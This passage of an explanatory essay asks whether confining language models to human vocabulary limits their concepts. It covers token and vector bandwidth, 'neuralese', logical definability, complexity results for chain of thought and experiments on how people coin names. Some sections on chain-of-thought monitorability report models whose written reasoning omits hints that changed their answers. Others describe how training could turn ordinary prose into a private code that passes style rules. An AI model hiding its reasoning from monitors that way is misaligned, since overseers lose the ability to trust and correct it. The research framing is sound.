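# Does Restricting a Language Model to Human Vocabulary Limit Its Concepts, and What Does That Mean for Interpretability?

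## What does it mean to restrict a model to human vocabulary?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by humans. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. A model takes in words and produces words, but in between it does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which need not correspond to words in a dictionary. Researchers disagree about how human vocabulary affects these models. It may limit them by forcing what they compute into words that people coined for other purposes, and it may also be the main reason anyone can follow what they are doing. Evaluating either claim requires some knowledge of how a model produces text, because "restricted to human vocabulary" can mean three different things.

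### How a model produces one token

Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, is a convenient example, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are pieces of text, often words or parts of words, from a fixed list of about 128,000. Each token on the list has an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The embeddings pass through 32 layers of computation. Each layer revises the vector at every position, partly by using the vectors at earlier positions, and these intermediate vectors are the model's internal representations. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens. A sampling routine then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text and its embedding to the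 model's input, and the process repeats.

Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TYLER*, write the cycle in two lines:

aₜ ~ p(· | xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = [xₜ ; emb(aₜ)]

Here xₜ is the run of embeddings so far, aₜ is the token drawn, and emb(aₜ) is its embedding.

A language model handles words at two points, when it looks up embeddings and when it picks a token. A concept, meaning a distinction that the model draws and reuses across many cases, doesn't have to correspond to a word at either point. For example, a network might represent sarcastic and sincere sentences with vectors in different regions, and use that difference in many replies, without ever producing the word "sarcastic".

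On hard problems, current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this text as a form of working memory and the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers might compute a partial product in its later layers and write down the digits, which its first layer can then use at the next step.

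Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the vectors from earlier positions stay in a cache after the model picks a token. But only layers above the one that produced a vector can read it. At later positions, for example, layers 21 and above can read what layer 20 produced, but layer 5 cannot.

### Three restrictions

One restriction applies to the tokens a model can emit. An ordinary language model must choose each token from a list, which for Llama 3 8B has 128,000 entries. The list includes fragments of words, so the model can still spell out a word nobody has used before, but it cannot put a raw vector where a token should go. Latent reasoning removes this last restriction. Lin and colleagues added three special tokens to a model's list. When the model picks one, a separate module writes four or eight vectors straight into the input. Later steps use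 these vectors, but the user never sees them.

People often call reasoning of this kind "neuralese". *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) introduced the word with a slightly different meaning, for the messages that cooperating AI agents learn to send each other. In one of the paper's games, two cars that cannot see each other must both cross an intersection without colliding, and they coordinate by exchanging vectors that no person designed. An observer cannot tell by looking at the vectors whether the cars are reporting their exact coordinates or only announcing when they enter and leave. A slide by Andreas and colleagues shows a small grid of numbers (1.0, 2.3, −0.3 and so on) beside its translation, "all clear".

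The word "neuralese" has since shifted from describing messages to describing thinking. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, uses it for a memory that spares a model from writing its thoughts down, and compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) uses it for any model reasoning in a form people cannot reliably read. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its reported reuse of layers concerns this sense. The post *What is neuralese?* uses the word more narrowly, for a stream of numbers that a model feeds back to itself in place of written notes.

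A different restriction would require the model to write its reasoning in ordinary prose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rubric that illustrates this requirement. A chain of thought gets the top legibility score of 4 only if it is easy to follow throughout and entirely in the language of the user's prompt. To check the rubric, the researchers garbled sound reasoning in various ways, including by encoding it in Base64, which turns text into an unbroken string of letters, digits and symbols. Legibility scores fell to between zero and half of the maximum. A model can produce Base64 from ordinary tokens, so such text meets the restriction on tokens but not the one on style.

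Emmons and colleagues offer the rubric as a measuring tool. If a developer rewarded high scores during training, the rubric would become a restriction. Korbak and colleagues warn that requiring a model to reason in a certain style might make its reasoning a worse guide to how it makes decisions.

The restriction can also apply to the words researchers use for a model's internals, in which case it limits their descriptions without changing the model. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a passage was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this label is misleading. In their view, the researchers had found a machine concept that overlaps with the human one but probably differs from it in systematic ways,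 so it should have its own name. They pursue this proposal by teaching models new words.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* applies the same limit to descriptions written by a machine. One copy of a language model turns an internal vector into a text explanation, another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The explanation must convey everything in existing words. A concept bottleneck model is stricter because it also limits the computation. The model must first predict a set of concepts that people have named, and may compute its answer only from those.

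The three restrictions can apply separately. A model can reason in English while its vectors encode distinctions that no one has named, and researchers can try to use English to describe the vectors of a model that reasons without words.

### What the bandwidth figures measure

Arguments that words limit models often begin by comparing the number of bits in a token with the number in a vector. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information, so a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) opens with a version of this comparison, with about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a vector of 2,560 numbers.

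The arithmetic is correct, but both numbers are upper limits, and the second is a very high one. A token carries 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, which they never are in running text. If the model gives one token a 90% chance and spreads the rest evenly, the choice carries about 2.1 bits on average. The figure for the vector measures storage capacity. It counts every pattern the memory could hold, whether or not the network ever produces that pattern or responds to it differently. If two vectors differ only in the last bit of one number, and every later computation comes out the same, that bit carries no information for the network.

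*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) includes these conditions in its formula. The capacity of m vectors is m × d_eff × log₂ B bits, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that have an effect and B is the number of values the model can distinguish in each. With 4,096 coordinates and 65,536 distinguishable values, one vector holds the full 65,536 bits. With 500 coordinates and four values (figures invented for illustration), it holds 1,000. The formula still assumes that every combination of values can occur.

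In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single vector can hold in practice. They froze a model and then, for each text separately, adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector's storage could hold at most about 3,860 tokens. The model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of book text, but this overstates what the vector held, since the model can guess a good deal of English prose unaided. Counting only the uncertainty that the vector removed, the gain was about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the storage. With random words instead of prose, the limit dropped to 792 tokens, but the gain in bits hardly changed.

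A vector can make a model recite a text without giving it anything to reason with. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as recovered if the model got 99% of the tokens right while seeing the correct preceding text at each step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that when the model had to continue from its own output, accuracy at 1,568 tokens averaged about 40%, because one early mistake throws off everything after it. The paper's own method requires perfect recovery and reached roughly 1,440 tokens. Placing one of the resulting vectors before a multiple-choice question lowered the model's accuracy, even when the model could still read the original text. On tasks where the model had to write its answer, performance collapsed almost entirely.

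These are specially built inputs. The model might make better use of the vectors it computes itself, but the evidence about those is more limited. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the information in the internal vectors of a small Llama model and finds that, within a given layer, it rises with the amount of preceding text and then levels off. The estimate depends on a second network that compresses the vectors, so the exact plateau deserves little weight.

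The comparison is also flawed on the token's side. The 16.6-bit limit applies only to what returns to the bottom layer, and the cache carries much more from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues widened the channel to the bottom layer by feeding the top vector back in along with each token. Their billion-parameter models matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. That gain is worthwhile and suggests that the narrow channel does limit the model, but it is far smaller than a four-thousandfold gap would lead one to expect.

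### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how well a reader can follow a text or representation and predict from it what the model will do. The score that Emmons and colleagues use measures only whether a person can follow along. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. No one can read that computation directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies in behavior. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several; in one, a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and changes its argument to suit each.

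A text can faithfully record a model's reasoning without being legible to people. For example, a model might do long division in Base64, where changing one encoded digit changes the final answer just as an error in the working should. The text would record the real calculation, but almost nobody could follow it.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is the opposite case, because its reasoning is easy to read but often omits what changed its answer. Emmons and colleagues scored its reasoning at 99.2% for legibility. But in earlier work that Young (2026) extends in *Lie to Me*, when a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 39% of the time. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with downloadable weights and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are rough, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave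 results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The legibility and hint tests also used different tasks. Emmons and colleagues scored only hard problems that the model had solved, where it plausibly needed the written steps, whereas taking a hint requires no working.

Ordinary prose can mislead a reader in a subtler way. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats the chain of thought as just another representation shaped by training to produce good outputs, though one that happens to be in English. Training could then change what a given passage of reasoning leads to without changing the model's overall behavior, until familiar sentences worked as a private code while still satisfying any rule about style.

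### Limit, help, both or neither

The usual view is that familiar words limit a model's abilities somewhat but make its reasoning easier for people to follow. Hashim describes the fear of neuralese in these terms, as a trade of readability for performance. Either half of this view could be wrong. Familiar words limit the model little if most of a vector's extra capacity goes unused, or if the model can express the same content in a longer string of ordinary tokens. They also help the reader less than they seem to if clear prose leaves out what decided the answer. Whether familiar words limit the model or help the reader may differ between the tokens a model emits, the style it reasons in and the terms researchers apply to its internals.

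## Does a fixed vocabulary limit what can be expressed, or only how briefly?

Long before language models existed, logicians asked whether a longer string of familiar words can always stand in for a missing one. Their theory of definitions gives a partial answer. An explicit definition introduces a new term P by stating, in terms the language already has, exactly when P applies:

∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x))

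In words, for every x, P is true of x exactly when the condition φ is. For example, anyone who has the word "parent" can define "grandparent" as "a parent of a parent".

Logicians require a definition to be eliminable and conservative. It is eliminable if readers can replace the new term with old ones wherever it occurs, and conservative if it doesn't let anyone prove a statement in the old terms that they couldn't prove without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, scholars usually credit these criteria to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, though Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz may have stated them first.

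Explicit definitions meet both requirements. If we replace "grandparent" with "parent of a parent" throughout any proof that uses it, the definition becomes the statement that a parent of a parent is a parent of a parent, which needs no proof, and every other step still follows from the ones before it. Logicians call a theory enlarged in this way a definitional extension. It has more words than the original theory but no new theorems in the original words. A fixed vocabulary that leaves out defined terms therefore makes statements longer without limiting what they can express.

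### The price in length

That limit can be severe. Suppose someone starts with the symbol a and defines 20 terms, each using the previous one twice:

t₁ = a + a

t₂ = t₁ + t₁

…

t₂₀ = t₁₉ + t₁₉

The 20 lines take 100 tokens if every term and sign counts as one token. Written out in full, t₂₀ contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies of a.

Replacing defined terms with their definitions lengthens proofs too. The number of lines stays the same, but any line that mentioned t₂₀ becomes about two million tokens long. Giving up lemmas, the intermediate results that a mathematician proves once and then cites, can lengthen a proof far more. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that theorems of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can be proved without lemmas. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose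 lemma-free proofs grow like a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, which gets taller as the theorems get larger. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. Statman and Orevkov built these theorems to be bad cases, and most proofs would grow much less.

In a famous example, Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory, defined the number 1 in a footnote to a 1956 volume, using many abbreviations. Mathias (1999) calculated in *The ineffable name of 1* that without the abbreviations, the definition takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links that show which symbols belong together. Printed, it would fill more than a million books of a thousand pages each. Mathias (2002) reports in *A Term of Length 4,523,659,424,929* that Bourbaki had suggested some tens of thousands of symbols.

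Mathias traces the explosion to Bourbaki's definition of "there is". To say that some x satisfies R, they replace every x in R with an expression meaning "some object that satisfies R, if any does". If R has length ℓ and contains x k times, each x becomes ℓ + 1 symbols, and the new length is ℓ − k + k(ℓ + 1) = ℓ(k + 1). In Mathias's example, R has 50 symbols, with x occurring twice and y five times. Adding "there is an x" triples both the length, to 150, and the number of y's, to 15. Adding "there is a y" then multiplies the length by 16, to 2,400. Adding them in the opposite order gives 3,900 symbols, although the two statements mean the same thing.

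Small changes in the starting vocabulary matter just as much. Bourbaki's first edition had a basic symbol for an ordered pair. The 1970 edition defined the pair from other terms, which increased the length of the term for the number 1 to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols. The logician Robert Solovay wrote the program that produced the exact figures. His email to Mathias, *Results* (Solovay, 1998), had already reduced an earlier estimate of 2 × 10⁷³ to this size.

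None of these numbers measures how complicated the idea of "one" is. Mathias gives another definition in Bourbaki's own notation, roughly "some Z with a member that equals all members of Z", which takes 176 symbols. The usual definition of the number n in set theory, as the set of all smaller numbers, grows like 2ⁿ when written out, because each number contains copies of all the earlier ones. Another definition of the same set grows only like n², and Solovay found one that grows like log n. A long expansion may therefore mean that the vocabulary lacks a useful word, or only that nobody has found a shorter definition.

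### Terms that no definition can replace

Unlike the terms discussed so far, some new terms cannot be defined in the old vocabulary. In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to prove this for a given term. His method is to find two situations that both fit the theory and agree on everything the old terms describe, but differ in where the new term applies. If such a pair exists, the new term has no definition in the old vocabulary, because a definition would make the new term apply to the same things in both situations.

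For example, suppose a family has one child and two parents, Alex and Sam. In one version Alex is the mother, and in the other Sam is. Every fact about who is whose parent is the same in both versions, so "mother" can't be defined using "parent" alone, however long the definition. If the vocabulary also includes "female", "mother" can be defined as "female parent".

According to the encyclopedia entry *Beth's theorem and Craig's theorem*, a theory implicitly defines a term if fixing the other terms leaves only one possibility for what it applies to. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that in first-order logic every such term also has an explicit definition using the other terms, though not necessarily a short one. So in this logic a new term either abbreviates something the old terms could already express or marks a difference they leave open. nLab's *Beth definability theorem* dates Alfred Tarski's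 treatment of a related logic to 1935.

People learn many concepts, such as the sound of a friend's voice, from examples and could not define them if asked. Padoa's test shows that this inability does not settle whether a definition exists. If the best everyday description is "low, slightly hoarse, with a northern accent", it does not define the friend's voice, because some stranger's voice will fit it too. But the vocabulary also includes digits. A recording is a list of numbers, and a long enough list can distinguish any two recordings that differ. For a finite collection of recordings, someone could therefore define the friend's voice by listing the ones that contain it, but that definition would not help identify the voice in a new phone call.

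A concept inside a language model can be given a definition that covers new cases, because the network is a finite calculation. A researcher could print the network's weights in ordinary digits and define the concept as "whatever input makes this part of the calculation come out above 0.5". For Llama 3 8B, the definition would contain billions of numbers. It would meet the logicians' requirements, but nobody could read it, let alone use it to recognize an instance. The argument from definitions therefore applies to concepts that networks learn from examples, but only in principle, as it does to Bourbaki's definition of the number 1, which takes 4.5 trillion symbols to write out. If the permitted words exclude measurements and code, the argument does not apply even in principle.

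A model restricted to a fixed set of tokens can also use terms that have no definition, since it can learn how to use a made-up word from 20 examples in its prompt. Only requiring it to write in established words would prevent this.

### When a new term pays for itself

Even when a definition exists, coining a word for it is not always worthwhile. Suppose a phrase of L tokens occurs n times in a text. Writing it out every time costs nL tokens. A writer who coins a term must still write the phrase once, in the definition, along with d extra tokens such as "from here on called". Each use of the term then costs s tokens. The reader also has to learn the term, at a cost c, measured as the number of tokens the reader could have read with the same effort. Coining saves effort when

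nL > L + d + ns + c

or, rearranged,

n(L − s) > L + d + c.

Suppose a two-token term replaces a 30-token phrase, and defining the term takes the phrase plus five extra tokens. Each use then saves 28 tokens. If learning the term takes no effort, two uses are enough, since 2 × 28 = 56 is more than 35. If learning it takes as much effort as reading 500 tokens, 20 uses are needed, since 20 × 28 = 560 is more than 535. These figures are invented. The learning effort, c, is the hardest of them to measure, but it has the largest effect on the result.

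It also differs between models and people. A model that met the term often in training has already learned it and needs no definition, so even one use saves it 28 tokens. A new human reader still has to learn the term, which takes the full effort c. If the term occurs ten times, the model saves 280 tokens compared with the full phrase, while the new reader needs the equivalent of 255 more. A larger audience doesn't help if everyone in it is new, because each reader has to learn the term separately. But if only one reader in ten is new, the average learning effort falls to 50, and four uses are enough to make the term worthwhile. Learning the term is also more worthwhile for readers who will meet it again in other documents, which is one reason specialists tolerate jargon that outsiders find exhausting. Training that rewards a model for short reasoning takes into account the tokens saved,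 but not the effort a new reader would need to learn the term.

The inequality tests one term at a time, so it can miss the value of several terms together. In the chain from t₁ to t₂₀, deleting t₁₀ and writing t₁₁ as t₉ + t₉ + t₉ + t₉ saves one token overall. By this test, neither t₁₀ nor any other term in the middle of the chain is worth having, yet deleting all of them adds about two million tokens. In *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell also saw a value in definitions that token counts don't measure. A definition of cardinal number, for example, analyzes a common idea and may therefore be a "notable advance".

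### What a model can compute with ordinary tokens

For language models, the question becomes which problems a model can solve if it must write its intermediate results in tokens from a fixed list. Mathematicians can answer this precisely by treating the model as a kind of computer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore do only a fixed number of operations one after another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that, under realistic limits on numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that many fairly easy problems fall outside TC⁰, including determining whether one point in a network of one-way links leads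 to another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. "Polynomial" here means that the number of tokens or steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one move: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it went. The text never contains the whole tape. To determine the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and retrieves the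 symbol it wrote. The set of possible moves does not grow with the input, so one fixed list of tokens is enough for inputs of any length. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in polynomial time, so the transformer can solve only problems in P.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. At each step, the paper's transformer looks up one gate's inputs, computes the gate's output, and writes it down as true or false. It can therefore evaluate any circuit of T gates in T steps, using only two different tokens for the intermediate results. Like a defined term, each written value can be reused in later steps without being worked out again. A circuit built like the chain from t₁ to t₂₀ takes 20 steps this way, but about a million if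 each value has to be recalculated every time it is used.

Both proofs use a simplified transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. They assume that attention splits evenly among the best matches, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that the network uses a slightly generalized form of normalization, the step that rescales vectors before each layer. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that covers softmax, the form of attention used in real models, but it allows an unlimited number of written steps. Li and colleagues keep precision fixed but allow a different transformer for every input length, and they store the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each position.

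As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, these theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, small transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. They solved the task when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing. This suggests that training can teach models to write useful steps when they are given examples, as these were.

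Neither proof depends on what the tokens mean. They could be "true" and "false" or any other pair of words the model can tell apart. Requiring the model to write ordinary English would make less difference than it seems, because English can also describe a machine's moves ("write a 1, go left, switch to state 4"), in perhaps ten tokens each. A reader could check every line of such a text and still not know what the calculation was for.

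### Where vectors need fewer steps

If ordinary tokens are enough to solve every problem in P, vectors cannot add much to what a model can compute in polynomial time, but they may help it compute answers faster. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies Coconut, a method in which a model skips choosing a token and feeds its final vector back in as the next input. The paper applies Coconut to graph reachability. The prompt lists the one-way links between points and names a starting point and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which can be reached from the start. The model must identify the reachable one.

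Zhu and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that solves this in D vector steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest route between two points. After c steps the vector is

(1/√|V_c|) × the sum of u_v over all points v in V_c

where V_c is the set of points within c links of the start and u_v is the embedding of point v. If the start r links to A and B, and A links to C, the vector begins as u_r, becomes (u_r + u_A + u_B)/√3, and then adds C. At every step, attention finds all the links that leave any point already in the sum and adds the points at their other ends. The model explores every route at once. When it has to answer, it checks which candidate is in the sum.

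A written version has to name the points one after another. For n points, the best written method that Zhu and colleagues could cite needs on the order of n² tokens. They left open whether a shorter method exists. Merrill and Sabharwal, who supplied the n² figure, suspected that one might.

The vector in this construction is a sum of embeddings of named points, so it contains no concept that lacks a token. A single token could carry the same information only if the vocabulary had a separate token for every possible set of points, and 30 points have more than a billion sets. Spelling a set out over several tokens requires a far smaller vocabulary. Specifying any one set drawn from 1,000 points takes 1,000 bits, or at least 61 tokens at 16.6 bits each.

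This brevity requires wide vectors. Zhu and colleagues give every point its own token and assume that all the embeddings are exactly perpendicular, so each vector needs at least as many numbers as the model has tokens. Llama 3 8B has far more tokens than numbers in each vector, so its embeddings could at best be nearly perpendicular, and it would be harder to tell which ones had been added together in a large sum. *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* (2026) gives another two-layer construction for the same problem, again for graphs up to a fixed size. The number of steps it takes matches the distance to the destination.

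### How firm is the gap?

Showing that vectors need fewer steps requires a proof that no short written solution exists. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) give such a proof for a simplified model of a transformer. Wherever the text is divided in two, only a fixed number of bits of summary and a fixed number of individual tokens can pass from the earlier part to the later part at each step. Deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another then takes a number of written tokens at least proportional to the number of links. To prove this, they construct pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step of a shorter chain.

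The proof by Tomlinson and colleagues also requires that the list of reasoning tokens grow only in proportion to the list of input tokens. With an unlimited list, a single token could store too much, such as a running count for an input of any length. The size of the vocabulary therefore directly affects how many steps a model must write.

How much vectors save depends on the graph. If 1,000 points form a single line, there are 999 links and the far end is 999 steps away, so exploring many routes at once doesn't help. In a tree where each point branches in two, 1,023 points have 1,022 links, but the farthest point is only nine steps from the root. Tomlinson and colleagues also show that when a problem consists of following one chain of pointers, the number of written tokens depends on the length of the chain, not the size of the whole input. In their tests, the reasoning length of OpenAI's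 GPT-5.2 grew roughly in line with problem size on reachability and two other tasks, which fits the theory.

Another argument for the gap does not depend on their simplified model. Li and colleagues observe that a very short written chain adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute, because there are so few possible chains. Twenty true-or-false tokens allow 1,048,576 chains. For an input about a million symbols long, a circuit of fixed depth can try all of these chains in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written. This works whenever the chain's length is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The same method fails for vectors whose width grows with the input, because even one step then has too many possible values to try.

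Xu and Sato (2025) turned this contrast into a general result in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. The number of written steps corresponds to the number of operations in a calculation, while the number of vector steps corresponds to its depth, the longest sequence of operations in which each depends on the one before. For example, a knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. A model that writes one result at a time needs about 1,023 steps, whereas a model that can hold a whole round in its vectors needs about ten.

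Vector reasoning with on the order of (log n)ᵏ steps solves exactly the problems that circuits of that depth can solve, while written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve no more than circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ can. Vector reasoning is therefore strictly more powerful if the deeper circuits are, as is widely believed. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input size and let its width grow polynomially. They also count steps rather than total arithmetic, arguing that each vector step does more work but uses parallel hardware better. In their experiments on graphs of 32 points, a transformer that looped its vectors reached 99% accuracy in six loops, while one that wrote tokens reached 88.2% in 32 steps and needed 64 to reach 100%. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested a different architecture and found that accuracy on routes of N links fell to chance with fewer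 than N vector steps, though that architecture was designed to let information cross only one link per step.

### What choosing a token adds

Xu and Sato also found a problem on which written reasoning does better. Some counting problems have efficient methods that depend on random trials. For instance, a program can estimate how many combinations of true and false satisfy a certain kind of formula by testing random combinations and extrapolating. A model that draws its tokens at random can run such a method as it writes. Vector reasoning, as Xu and Sato define it, contains no randomness until the model produces its answer, so it can't do the same, assuming that random methods of this kind sometimes have no equally good deterministic substitute. The advantage comes from the randomness rather than the words, and the theorem doesn't cover a model that adds random numbers to its vectors.

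Picking a token may also clean up errors. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, point out that if a small error in the final vector does not change which token comes out on top, the next step starts from exactly the same embedding as it would have without the error. A vector fed back directly carries its error along. If each step multiplies the existing error by λ and adds fresh random noise with an average squared size of v, the average squared error after M steps is

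v(1 − λ²ᴹ)/(1 − λ²).

With λ = 1.1 this reaches 27v after ten steps and keeps growing exponentially. With λ = 0.9 it is 4.6v after ten steps and never exceeds 5.3v.

The comparison favors tokens less than Zou and colleagues suggest. Their guarantee for tokens covers only errors too small to change which token is chosen. A larger error puts a wrong token in the text, and later steps will rely on it. Vectors also don't have to accumulate noise. The network that Zhu and colleagues constructed removes every point whose weight in the sum falls below a threshold and then makes the remaining weights equal, so it too starts each step without noise from the previous one.

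It is less certain whether trained models use vectors in this way. In Zhu and colleagues' small trained model, the vectors were closer to the embeddings of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, questioned how general this is, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites them for the finding that a vector fed back in often behaves like its nearest token. When that happens, most of the information the vector could carry is lost, and the model gains little over one that writes out the token.

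## How do people come by new technical words?

Readers can learn from a definition what a term abbreviates, but not why people wanted the term. People often use a technical word for years before anyone defines it carefully, and some useful words came out of failed arguments. Psychologists can watch the early stages in a laboratory, where people coin a name within minutes. For terms that took decades to settle, the evidence comes from the history of science and mathematics. This evidence is richer than the laboratory evidence but harder to test.

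### Shortening a description

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, which is a black figure made of seven simple shapes. A figure might look like a dancer, a rabbit or nothing in particular. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the matching set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

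Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Most of the drop came between the first and second rounds. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and by the fourth round was saying "the ice skater".

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the short phrases were ones the pairs had already agreed on. A figure also gets easier to pick out as fewer cards remain, which could shorten descriptions too. But if directors had still been relying on elimination in the sixth round, descriptions would have shrunk about as much with each successive card as they did in the first. They shrank by 4.6 words per card in the first round and by only 0.4 in the sixth. The share of figures that took only a simple phrase from the director and an "okay" from the matcher rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the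 last.

Agreement matters because a speaker can safely shorten a description only if they know the listener has followed it. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who ran similar games in the 1960s, found that speakers shortened their phrases only when listeners could talk back. According to *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, people who overhear the whole conversation without taking part arrange the figures less accurately than those who take part.

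Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, ran the game online with 83 pairs who typed to each other, which gave them enough text to see which words disappear. Use of words like "the" and "it" fell by more than 90% between the first round and the last, while use of nouns fell by only 59%. Words that vanished at the same time tended to come from the same phrase, which suggests that speakers dropped whole phrases, such as "with her leg in the air", rather than only trimming function words. Speakers also shortened their description of a figure more after their partner had chosen it correctly than after a mistake, and this effect was specific to that figure.

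The words that lasted were mostly ones that a speaker had used for a single figure at the start. The most distinctive word in an opening description survived to the last round between 24% and 31% of the time, compared with at most 7% for a word picked at random. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of distinctiveness, since a random word is often "the" or "a". But about 43% of the words in the final round had not appeared in the first description of the figure. One pair, for example, only thought of "portrait" in the third round. Different pairs settled on different names for the same figure and kept using them.

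At this stage only two people share a name, and earlier experiments reviewed by Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers don't carry it over to a new partner. (*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that AI agents can succeed at such games without forming names for a particular partner.) A technical term has to spread beyond the first pair. The model in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020) predicts that people will start partly afresh with each new partner, but become more willing to reuse a name as they meet more partners.

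Being in a larger group can also change the kind of name people adopt. *Instituting interaction* describes an experiment in which players had to tell each other where they were in a maze. They started with concrete descriptions, such as a route or what part of the maze looked like. Some later switched to coordinates like "A1", which worked in a maze of any shape. Players who changed partners within a community made this switch more readily than pairs who stayed together. Perhaps this is because new partners could learn to count rows and columns but wouldn't understand names that depended on a history they didn't share.

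It is also unclear whether a pair that agrees on "the ice skater" has formed a concept or just labeled one picture. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), each member of 151 pairs described 20 tangrams alone, played the game with ten other tangrams, and then described the original 20 again. Partners' descriptions of the figures they had never discussed became more alike, and the more a figure resembled one from the game, the more its description resembled the one used there. This suggests that the names applied to a kind of shape rather than a single picture. But the effect was small, about 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. It was also only slightly larger for figures resembling those the pair had discussed repeatedly, so some of it may have come from partners picking up each other's general style.

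### Naming a part that keeps coming back

A new cook might need to hear "melt the butter, then stir in the flour", while an experienced one needs only "make a roux". McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, which studies how such words arise among people building block towers. Unlike "the ice skater", "roux" names a step that fits into many larger procedures.

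Forty-nine pairs took part online. In each pair, an "architect" saw a picture of two towers side by side, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, and typed instructions to a "builder" who couldn't see the picture or reply. There were only three different towers. Each of the three possible pairings came up four times over 12 trials, so every tower appeared eight times.

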